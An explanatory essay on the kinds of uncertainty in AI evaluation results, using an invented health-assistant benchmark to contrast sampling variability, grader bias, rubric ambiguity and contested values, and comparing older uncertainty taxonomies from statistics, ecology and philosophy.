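# Types of uncertainty in evaluating AI systems and the remedy that suits each

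## How an AI evaluation produces a result, and where doubt enters

An AI evaluation is a procedure for giving an AI system tasks, scoring its responses and drawing a conclusion about the system. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and researchers use them to compare methods. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right. Like any measurement, it can be imprecise or wrong. Uncertainty in an evaluation is doubt about whether the number supports the conclusion people draw from it.

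Papers often report results without stating that doubt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues, who screened 46,114 articles from six major venues and studied 445 papers on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) in detail. Only 16% of those 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of the reported differences may be real, but readers cannot tell which. Error bars usually cover only chance. They leave out the uncertainty from a scoring rule that two readers would apply differently, or from a grader that makes the same mistake on every answer.

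### From a claim to a percentage

Take an invented case. A developer has built an assistant that answers health questions from the public, and wants to claim that at least 80% of its answers are acceptable. To test the claim the developer collects 400 questions. Each question is an *item*, and the assistant answers each one once. A *grader* then scores the answers. A grader can be an answer key, a program, a person or a model; here it is a second language model, a *model grader*, which compares each answer with a *rubric*, the written criteria for an acceptable answer, and returns a pass or a fail. It passes 336 answers. Writing $s_i = 1$ for a pass on item $i$ and $s_i = 0$ for a fail, the score is the average

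$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400} s_i = \frac{336}{400} = 0.84.$$

The developer concludes that the claim holds because 84% is more than 80%. The margin is 16 answers. If 17 of the 336 passes should have been fails and the other grades are right, the score drops to 79.75%.

Arithmetic alone does not justify that last step. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give the general form as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. They list three conditions that together suffice for inferring expected performance on further items of the same kind from a score on test items. The test data must be independent of the model, so the developer must not have trained the assistant on these 400 questions. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough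 of them. A decision to release the assistant needs further assumptions, for instance that a rule based on the score reflects what people stand to gain and lose, and treats different groups of users fairly. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare this reasoning to a bridge with several spans, an image they take from the measurement theorist Kane. If one span fails, the conclusion can fail even though the other spans hold.

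### The target quantity

Before asking how far off 84% might be, the developer has to define the *target quantity*, which is the exact quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes stating it as the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. For the health assistant, that could be the share (amount) of acceptable advice (concept) in its answers (instances) to the questions its users ask (population).

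A mistake in any of the four blanks can make the result wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a search assistant whose makers want to know how often it produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If the makers use outputs from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, they will vastly overestimate how often it does so.

A percentage alone also leaves unclear which population of questions it describes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the potential items similar to those in the set. The estimate may be 84% for both, but it is more uncertain for generalized accuracy because the test could have contained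 different questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The health developer's claim is about generalized accuracy, the share of acceptable answers over all questions of the sort that users will ask the assistant.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) takes the same view and treats the items as draws from an unseen "question universe". It also splits the score on each item into two parts,

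$$s_i = m_i + e_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the average score the system would get if someone asked it question $i$ endlessly, and $e_i$ is the departure from that average on one particular occasion. The average of $m_i$ over the whole universe is the target. Running the same 400 questions again changes only the $e_i$, while drawing 400 new questions changes the $m_i$ as well.

The concept is harder to pin down than the population, because nobody can observe "acceptable" directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which treats evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, describes four levels between an idea and a number. A *background concept* is the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word. A *systematized concept* is an explicit definition. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as rubrics and annotation guidelines, and the fourth is the measurements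 themselves. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people with a stake in the outcome, such as patients, argue about what "acceptable" should mean without having to understand the grader. A developer who writes a rubric without first writing a definition still chooses a meaning, but does so in the rubric, where few outsiders will look.

### Five doubts about the 84%

The result can be in doubt for five different reasons, and each gives a different objection to the developer's figure.

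| Kind of uncertainty | Definition | The doubt about the 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Variability | Real differences in outcome from one occasion, user or setting to another | Another run over the same questions might give a different score |
| Limited evidence | Doubt that remains because the evaluator has observed too few cases, or unsuitable ones | Other questions might give a different score |
| Ambiguity | Doubt about what an item, an instruction or a rubric means | The rubric has two readings, and the score depends on which one the grader follows |
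| Contested values | Disagreement about what counts as good or acceptable that persists when people agree on the facts and the wording | People disagree about whether some of the answers are acceptable |
| Weak scoring | Scores that depart from the standard they should apply, through error, bias or a badly designed scoring rule | The grader passes some answers that it should fail, and fails some that it should pass |

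*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that sampling, hardware and the surrounding environment all make a language model's results vary, yet evaluators often treat these models as deterministic. The variability is easy to overlook because people expect a computer program to behave the same way each time.

Ambiguity, contested values and weak scoring are easy to confuse because each can lead two graders to give the same answer different marks. Suppose the rubric requires the assistant to "recommend medical care where needed". A user describes a headache that has lasted three days, and the assistant suggests rest and a painkiller without mentioning a doctor. One grader takes "where needed" to cover any symptom that could turn out to be serious, and fails the answer. Another takes it to cover only symptoms that, as described, point to danger, and passes it. This is ambiguity, because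 the graders disagree about what the rubric's wording means. Now suppose a different user wants to drink less but not to stop, and the assistant offers a plan for cutting down. Two physicians can agree on the medicine and on what the rubric means but still mark the answer differently, because they hold different values. One puts the user's own wishes first, and the other thinks health advice should aim at abstinence. If the assistant recommends twice the safe dose of a drug and a grader passes the answer because it reads well, the scoring is weak, since the rubric's wording is clear and no physician would defend the mark.

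Real graders disagree over wording in this way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined disputed marks on essays from the Thai bar exam. On one answer, three human examiners and three model graders agreed about which legal citation the candidate had left out but disagreed about which band of the marking scheme applied, which the regulations didn't settle. One examiner read the scheme strictly in all three disputed cases, two read it generously in all three, and the model graders gave marks in between each time. A benchmark could adopt any examiner's reading as the truth and stay within the regulations, but the choice would change the measured agreement of the model graders.

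In other data the cause of disagreement is harder to see, and the rate of disagreement is a poor guide to it. HealthBench, OpenAI's evaluation of health assistants, is a real example similar to the invented case. A model grader checks replies against rubric criteria, and physicians have judged many replies against some of the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply and one criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. But these two factors, missing context and ambiguous phrasing, explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest was specific to individual cases, and neither the medical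 specialty nor the text of the case predicted it well.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians sort errors by what happens when someone repeats the measurement. *Variance* is scatter: each repetition lands somewhere different around a long-run average, and averaging many repetitions smooths the differences out. *Bias* is the distance between that long-run average and the target quantity, and it persists however often one repeats. If $\theta$ is the target and $E$ stands for the long-run average, the expected squared error of the score is

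$$E\big[(\bar{s}-\theta)^2\big] = \big(E[\bar{s}]-\theta\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}),$$

the square of the bias plus the variance. The formula follows from writing $\bar{s}-\theta$ as $(\bar{s}-E[\bar{s}]) + (E[\bar{s}]-\theta)$ and squaring, since the cross term averages to zero.

In the health example, if the assistant happens to phrase several borderline answers well in one run, that adds to the variance. A grader that tends to pass fluent but wrong answers introduces bias, because it raises the score in every run. Using 4,000 questions instead of 400 would give the developer a steadier score, but it would still be too high by just as much.

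*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found both random variation and systematic bias in model graders. With sampling randomness switched on, a grader's verdicts on the same item were 86% consistent across repeated trials, and averaging can deal with the remaining variation. But when a grader compares two answers and favours whichever comes first, that preference can skew the majority verdict even after averaging. Agreement between different graders was lower, at 76%.

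Whether an error counts as bias or variance also depends on what would change if the evaluation were repeated. A grader's leniency is bias for a developer who will only ever use that grader, but it is part of the variance between graders if the grader is treated as one pick from several reasonable ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured that variance for three model graders on 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders made up 43.8% of the variance in the score, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a model grader, differences between questions within the same category accounted for 72.2%. Messing also shows why the usual error bar misleads when the choice of grader matters. The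 bar shrinks as items are added but the grader's offset does not, so with more data the bar more often fails to include the target value.

An evaluator also cannot always correct a grader's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced HealthBench's original grader with another model, Gemma-4-31B, and found the new one more lenient on criteria specific to a single conversation and stricter on the 34 general criteria. It therefore compares models only under the same grader, and does not compare their scores with published ones.

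### Reliability and validity

Writers on AI evaluation have adopted two terms from the theory of educational and psychological testing. *Reliability* is the degree to which a procedure gives consistent results when repeated. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and partner bodies, counts variation in scores across samples of similar tasks and across qualified raters as error. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Because validity depends on the interpretation, the same 84% could be good evidence that the assistant's answers meet the rubric but poor evidence that people who follow them end up healthier.

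A valid conclusion needs a reasonably reliable procedure, but reliability is not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* describes how a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while systematically missing part of what it should cover. If all 400 questions were about colds and headaches, the developer might see 84% on every run and still know nothing about how the assistant handles chest pain. Validity is also broader than freedom from bias. Bias is distance from a target already chosen, while an argument about validity can show that the evaluator chose the wrong target.

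Some claims need more validity than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original method for collecting images, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. ImageNet scores are therefore much better evidence that one model beats another than that a model has a given error rate. The health developer's claim is the more fragile kind because it is about an absolute level of performance.

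### A model's confidence in its own answers

AI researchers also use words such as "uncertainty" and "confidence" for the doubt that a model expresses about its own output. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) defines the field of uncertainty quantification this way. If the health assistant ends a reply with "I am 90% sure", that figure is part of the reply. The developer's doubt about the 84% is separate and would exist even if the assistant never expressed any confidence.

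A model's stated confidence would help its users if it were *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Current models often are not. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The developer therefore cannot check the 84% by averaging the assistant's stated confidence in its answers.

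An evaluation can measure calibration itself, as *ConfidenceBench* does, and the resulting score is then open to the same five doubts as any other result. Both senses also apply to the model grader, which can attach a confidence to each verdict. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) divides a grader's uncertainty into the traditional categories of aleatoric, which here means the spread of expert opinion about an item, and epistemic, the grader's lack of information about where that opinion lies. In a controlled test, a leading model judged dice whose true bias the researchers knew, and its stated confidence, taken at face value, did not predict its actual error. On that evidence, the developer would have little reason to trust a grader's 336 passes more if it reported 95% certainty in each.

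## Earlier classifications of uncertainty and the case for separate treatments

The five kinds of doubt about the developer's 84% come from older classifications in statistics, ecology and philosophy. These classifications address other problems, such as nuclear accidents and endangered species, and they differ on where some kinds of uncertainty belong. Most also include advice on how to handle each kind.

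### Chance and ignorance

The oldest scheme divides uncertainty into *aleatory* (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces the terms to reliability engineering and the idea to the first formal work on probability in the late 1600s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which epistemic uncertainty is the part that more knowledge could reduce and aleatory uncertainty is the rest. It borrows the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%. Her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatory. If she instead put the chance at 20% on very little data, her uncertainty about the estimate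 itself would be epistemic. The distinction is still in standard use, and a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explains it with a fair coin, for which more data cannot improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), analysts describe aleatory uncertainty with a probability distribution and carry it through their calculations, whereas they try to reduce epistemic uncertainty by gathering information or improving the model. In the health example, the change in the assistant's answer when someone asks the same question twice is aleatory. Doubt about the questions the developer never asked is epistemic, even though chance decided which 400 questions ended up in the test, because the developer could reduce it by asking more of them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains more generally that aleatory uncertainty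 is randomness in the process that produces the data, so it does not decrease as the sample grows.

The pair works less well for the other doubts about the 84%. When two graders read "recommend medical care where needed" differently, their disagreement comes from neither chance nor a missing fact about the headache. Collecting more data, the usual treatment for epistemic uncertainty, would not help, even if one calls the doubt epistemic because nobody knows which reading is right. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) similarly argues that the pair is too crude for the uncertainty in language models' own outputs, and calls for a classification by source.

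### Uncertainties to model and uncertainties to discuss

Simon French, a statistician who spent much of his career advising on risk and decisions, published a list of ten types of uncertainty in 1995. In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2026) admits that the list missed some. The list's most important distinction is between uncertainties that an analyst can model, usually with probability, and uncertainties that people have to resolve by working out what they mean and want.

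*Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* (French et al., 2020) describes nine types of uncertainty that officials face after a release of radiation, in three groups. The first group concerns the outside world and consists of gaps in scientific knowledge, the behaviour of other people, and chance events such as the weather. The second consists of errors that the analysis introduces through the choice of model and settings, approximations in the computer code, and the mismatch between any model and reality. The third concerns the people making the decision, who may be unclear about what their words mean, disagree about values, or be unsure whether the analysis is good enough to act on.

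French and colleagues recommend a different treatment for each type of uncertainty. They recommend probability for the weather. For gaps in knowledge, they favour Bayesian methods, which express a state of knowledge as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. They add sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the decision changes. For errors introduced by the analysis, they suggest comparing several models and putting numerical bounds on computational errors.

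They treat unclear language as "entirely different" from all of these. Their example is the "maximal permitted level" of radiation in food. More measurements of the food won't settle whether the phrase means that food below the level is safe and food above it is unsafe. They recommend workshops in which a facilitator keeps pressing participants to say what they mean by phrases such as "health effects". Values also need deliberation, because people can agree on all the science and still want different things. After an accident, the authorities may want above all to keep doses below a threshold, while residents may care as much about reviving the local economy. Sensitivity analysis can help here too, by showing which disagreements would not alter the decision and so don't need to be settled.

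### A treatment for each source

Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002), in *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, went further and paired every source of uncertainty with a treatment in a single table. They divide uncertainty into epistemic, by which they mean uncertainty about determinate facts, and *linguistic*, which arises from language. On the epistemic side they list six sources:

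- measurement error, for which they recommend statistical techniques and intervals;
- systematic error, where the remedy is to recognise the bias and remove it;
- natural variation, which they describe with probability distributions or intervals;
- inherent randomness, which also calls for probability distributions;
- model uncertainty, which they treat by testing the model against observations and revising it;
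- subjective judgement, which they express as degrees of belief or imprecise probabilities.

Earlier classifications of linguistic uncertainty distinguish several kinds of unclear language, each with its own treatment, such as clarifying what an ambiguous term means or specifying the context of a statement.

Regan and colleagues disagree with French and colleagues about vague words. For a term with borderline cases, Regan and colleagues include fuzzy sets among the possible treatments. An object can belong to a fuzzy set to a degree, so an answer might be 0.6 acceptable. French and colleagues reject fuzzy methods for making decisions, because decision-makers need to settle what they mean, and modelling their unclarity doesn't do that. The better approach depends largely on who controls the words. An ecologist applying the word "endangered" inherits a term with borderline cases, and any sharp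 cut-off will put two nearly identical populations in different classes. The health developer wrote the rubric and can rewrite it, so French's advice fits that case better.

### Uncertainty about values, options and possibilities

The fourth scheme comes from philosophy. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, start from Leonard Savage's decision theory, which represents a decision as a grid. The rows are the available actions, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of taking that action in that state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is uncertain only about whether the sixth is rotten. The cook knows what each action would lead to in either case, and how good or bad that would be.

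Bradley and Drechsler call this *state uncertainty* and accept that a single set of probabilities can represent it, provided that the decision maker has enough information to assign them. They then identify three other types:

- *Ethical uncertainty* is doubt about how much value to attach to a consequence. A buyer may know every specification of two cars and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety.
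- *Option uncertainty* is doubt about what an action would lead to in a given state. An umbrella may not keep its owner dry in the rain if the wind turns it inside out.
- *State-space uncertainty* is doubt about whether the list of possible states is complete. Most people planning for Japan's future before 2011 would have left out a tsunami followed by a nuclear meltdown.

All three have counterparts in the health evaluation. Evaluators can face ethical uncertainty about whether a plan for cutting down on alcohol is a good answer. They face option uncertainty about what would happen to a user who followed the plan, and state-space uncertainty because users may ask a kind of question nobody thought to include.

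Bradley and Drechsler also rank uncertainty by *severity*, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to complete ignorance. Uncertainty is mild when a person has enough information for a precise judgement, and severe when the information supports only a partial or imprecise one. They follow economists in using "ambiguity" for severe uncertainty about facts, where no precise probability is justified. French instead uses the word for unclear wording, as do Regan and colleagues, and it has that meaning in the five kinds.

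### Where the schemes disagree

The table shows the four schemes' nearest equivalents to each of the five kinds of uncertainty. A dash means the scheme has no category for that kind.

| Kind | Traditional pair | French and colleagues | Regan and colleagues | Bradley and Drechsler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability | Aleatory | Chance events; behaviour of other people | Epistemic: natural variation, inherent randomness | State or option uncertainty |
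| Limited evidence | Epistemic | Gaps in knowledge | Epistemic: model uncertainty, subjective judgement | State uncertainty, often severe; state-space uncertainty |
| Ambiguity | – | Ambiguity and lack of clarity | Linguistic | – |
| Contested values | – | Value, social and ethical uncertainty | – | Ethical uncertainty |
| Weak scoring | Epistemic | Errors of modelling and analysis | Epistemic: measurement error, systematic error | – |

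The word "epistemic" covers different kinds of uncertainty in different columns. Under the traditional pair, natural variation is the standard example of uncertainty that is not epistemic. Regan and colleagues count it as epistemic because there is a fact about how a population varies, which an ecologist may not know. French and colleagues allow that even chance events can be seen as a special case of lack of knowledge, though they still list them separately.

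Regan and colleagues classify measurement error as epistemic uncertainty, since the thing being measured has a true value that the instrument misses. That is reasonable, but an evaluator who therefore collects more data will not fix a grader that passes fluent, wrong answers. French's grouping is more useful here because it separates errors that the analysis introduces from gaps in knowledge about the world. The five kinds keep that separation by giving weak scoring its own row.

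Contested values only partly match Bradley and Drechsler's ethical uncertainty, which is one person's doubt about what to value. The two physicians who mark the drinking plan differently may both be sure of their judgments. In that case the developer is the one in doubt, because the developer has to decide whose standard the evaluation should apply. French's category is closer because it starts from the fact that different people have different priorities.

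French and colleagues warn that their nine types of uncertainty overlap and that their list is incomplete. The same caution applies to the five types here.

### The argument for matching

The argument that each kind of uncertainty needs its own treatment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sources of doubt differ in what would remove them.
2. A remedy reduces doubt only by acting on its source.
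3. So no single remedy reduces every kind of doubt, and an evaluator needs to know the source before choosing a remedy.

The distinction between bias and variance helps support the first premise, since adding questions reduces only the variance, while correcting the grader reduces the bias. But bias is the distance from the target $\theta$, here the true share of acceptable answers, so it is undefined until someone decides what "acceptable" means.

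Suppose the rubric has two readings, with true shares $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. As the developer adds questions, the score settles on some value $c$. Whatever that value is,

$$|c-\theta_A| + |c-\theta_B| \;\geq\; |\theta_A-\theta_B|,$$

because the distance from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$ cannot be longer than a route between them that passes through $c$. The errors under the two readings therefore always add up to at least the gap between the readings. More data can move the error from one reading to the other, but only a choice between the readings gets rid of it.

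Contested values produce the same inequality, with $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ now standing for two physicians' standards. A clearer rubric resolves a misunderstanding, but it does not settle the disagreement over the drinking plan, because the physicians would disagree about which rubric to write. Someone has to decide whose standard counts, or report a result for each.

The second premise is nearly obvious, but it is easy to forget in practice because many remedies bring some improvement. A thousand extra questions will narrow the error bar whether or not sampling was the main problem. Most of the variance came from the graders on one of Messing's two benchmarks and from the questions on the other, so the best remedy for one would have been a poor choice for the other.

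The conclusion also assumes that no single action addresses every source of uncertainty. A developer could redo the evaluation with more questions, repeated runs, a new rubric, an agreed standard and better graders. This would address every source, but it combines several remedies, and the developer would pay for each. The conclusion rules out only a remedy that works for every source. One remedy can still help with two problems, as when a clearer rubric also reduces careless grading.

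### Could one probability cover everything?

Many Bayesians would reject the argument because they hold that probability measures a person's degree of belief, and that a person can have a degree of belief about anything. French quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who held that people should use probabilities to describe their uncertainty about any quantity whose value they don't know. The health developer could then give probability $p$ to one reading of the rubric and $1-p$ to the other, do the same for the physicians' standards and the grader's errors, and combine all of these into a single distribution for the true score.

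French, who has called himself a Bayesian since 1971, argues against Lindley on this point, "even though I should dearly like it to be true". Some uncertainties come from being unclear about one's own aims, which modelling does not clarify. Modelling also leaves some uncertainty about how good a model is, because a second model that assesses the first can itself be questioned, and so on without end.

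Averaging over the rubric's two readings gives an expected score of $p\,\theta_A + (1-p)\,\theta_B$, which lies between the two shares but isn't the true share under either reading. Experiments on the assistant can't inform $p$, because the developer is free to choose the reading. Using a probability makes more sense when someone else wrote the rubric and the developer is trying to work out what they intended, since there may then be a fact to discover.

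Bradley and Drechsler reply more generally that one can often convert other types of uncertainty into uncertainty about facts, but that the resulting uncertainty is more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. To convert ethical uncertainty, for example, one can treat "it is better to respect the user's wishes than to aim for abstinence" as true or false and assign it a probability. But such propositions are much harder to settle than ordinary factual ones, and few people could defend a precise probability.

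Option uncertainty behaves the same way. One could describe the state of the world in enough detail to determine what the umbrella will do, including the wind and the holes in the fabric, but nobody can list every relevant condition. One could instead define a state by what each action would lead to, but it is then hard to find probabilities for a long list of "if I did this, that would happen" statements. For state-space uncertainty, one can add a catch-all state, "anything else", but its probability and consequences are both unknown. Where even the possible consequences may be unforeseen, Bradley and Drechsler think no conversion is available.

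Severity matters because a single probability can hide it. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair, and someone who has never seen the coin before, may both say 50%. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments suggest that people treat the two situations differently. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. Most also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which implies $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. No single probability function fits both choices. Bradley and Drechsler suggest using a set of probability functions instead, with a larger set for more severe uncertainty, and a set of utility functions when the severe uncertainty is about values.

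This reply is not decisive. Ellsberg's subjects may have been irrational, as a strict follower of Savage would say. The claim that conversion increases severity rests on worked cases, without a scale for comparing the severity of a moral doubt with that of a factual one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant when someone is forced to decide. A developer who must release or withdraw the assistant today may have good reason to combine all the uncertainties into one number.

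A Bayesian can represent uncertainty from the sampling of questions and from the grader's errors in one distribution, but the two still need different remedies. A model used to compare how informative 500 more questions or 500 expert checks of the grades would be must contain a separate term for each source.

### The moving line between chance and ignorance

Another objection is that the same uncertainty can change category when the model changes, which makes a rule that assigns remedies by category look arbitrary. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that a die roll is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic information. The roll counts as aleatory, or due to chance, only relative to a model that leaves that information out.

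*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of a chatbot. At any fixed point in a conversation, the remaining uncertainty is irreducible given what the user has said so far. But the chatbot can remove some of that uncertainty by asking a follow-up question, so it is unclear whether what it removed was aleatory or epistemic. The post cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose the label and use it to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

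Even the mathematical definitions conflict. In the post's example, a learner predicting a yes-or-no outcome has narrowed the possibilities to two: the outcome is always yes, or it is always no. One common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which puts it at its maximum here. Another measures it by how many possibilities remain, which puts it close to zero, since only two are left out of a continuous range. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also don't separate well in practice. The post reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods meant to separate them and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates.

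Bickford Smith and colleagues explain part of the confusion. They show that researchers use each term for several quantities that can come apart. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin $n$ times in order to estimate its bias. The entropy of the tosses, a measure of their unpredictability, is $n \log 2$ and grows without limit. The uncertainty about the bias can meanwhile shrink towards zero. Anyone who treats the randomness in the data as the irreducible part of the uncertainty about the bias will get the wrong answer. They propose a cleaner split,

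$$\underbrace{H[p_n(y\mid x)]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{H[p_n(y\mid x)] - H[p_\infty(y\mid x)]}_{\text{reducible}} \;+\; \underbrace{H[p_\infty(y\mid x)]}_{\text{irreducible}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, $p_n(y\mid x)$ is the model's prediction of an outcome $y$ from an input $x$ after $n$ pieces of data, and $p_\infty$ is the prediction it would approach with unlimited data. The split is well defined, but only for a given type of model and a given source of data. If either changes, so does the irreducible part.

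These critics are writing about a model's predictions, but their point also applies to evaluation results. If the health assistant's answers vary because its software picks words at random, the developer can remove this seemingly irreducible variability by switching the randomness off. If answers vary between users, the developer can record each user's age, which may explain some of the variation.

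The objection seriously weakens any scheme that classifies uncertainties by whether they are reducible *in principle*. Matching a remedy to an uncertainty depends on a narrower question, which is what the evaluator could change to reduce the doubt, given the target quantity and the way of testing. That question can be answered once the developer has said what stays fixed. If users will receive randomly varying answers, switching off the randomness in the test changes the system under evaluation, so the developer should measure the variation instead. If users will receive the version without randomness, the developer should test that version. The category does depend on the set-up, and so does the right remedy. The ICLR post reaches a similar practical view, advising researchers to look at the sources of uncertainty and the task at hand instead of trying to sort everything into two classes.

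### Intervals for every number

Regan, Colyvan and Burgman themselves raise the possibility of treating all numerical uncertainty with intervals, which would make much of the sorting unnecessary. The analyst gives each uncertain quantity a lower and an upper bound, whatever the reason for the doubt, and carries the bounds through the calculation. They recognise that this approach has a drawback.

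In the health example, with 400 questions and a score of 84%, the usual 95% interval for sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points either way, or 80.4% to 87.6%. If the developer also cannot rule out that up to 17 of the 336 passes are wrong, the score could be as much as 4.25 points lower. Extending the lower end of the interval to allow for this worst case gives a range of about 76.2% to 87.6%, which no longer supports the claim of at least 80%.

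The wide interval shows how much is in doubt, but not what to do about it. With 1,600 questions and the same possible share of wrong passes, the lower end rises only to about 78%. With unlimited questions it reaches 79.75%, still short of the target, so in this case the developer cannot establish the claim by adding questions and has to check the grades. The developer can see this only by keeping the two parts of the interval separate. Intervals also discard information about which values are more likely. It may be very improbable that all 17 doubtful passes are wrong, but that case still sets the lower bound.

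The proposal covers only numerical uncertainty. A developer can report the scores under two readings of a rubric as the ends of an interval, which is better than hiding one score. But a user who wants to know whether the assistant's advice is acceptable still needs to know which reading the developer means.

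## Variability: when the outcome itself changes from run to run

The developer's 84% comes from one answer to each of the 400 questions. Suppose the developer puts the same questions to the assistant a second time. The assistant passes both times on 316 questions and fails both times on 44. Of the other 40, it passes 20 only in the first run and 20 only in the second. Both runs score 84%, even though a tenth of the individual results have changed. Someone who asks one of those 40 questions may get an acceptable answer today and an unacceptable one tomorrow.

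### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same reply every time.

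Models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero gave 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put his birthplace in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The replies differ because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects that order, so a reply can change with how busy the server is. The rounding matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

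In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how scores varied when they ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the same model's standard deviation with the 16-bit format was only 1.04 points.

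Agents are models that take a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It tested three models, each with two *scaffolds* (programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

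The computing environment can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, and the score didn't clearly change. Beyond that, the agent could try approaches that need a lot of memory, and its score rose by almost 4 points. Strict and generous limits therefore test somewhat different abilities. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, at 1.54 points for five times the memory. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, notes that environments can also drift after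 release because the outside software they depend on changes.

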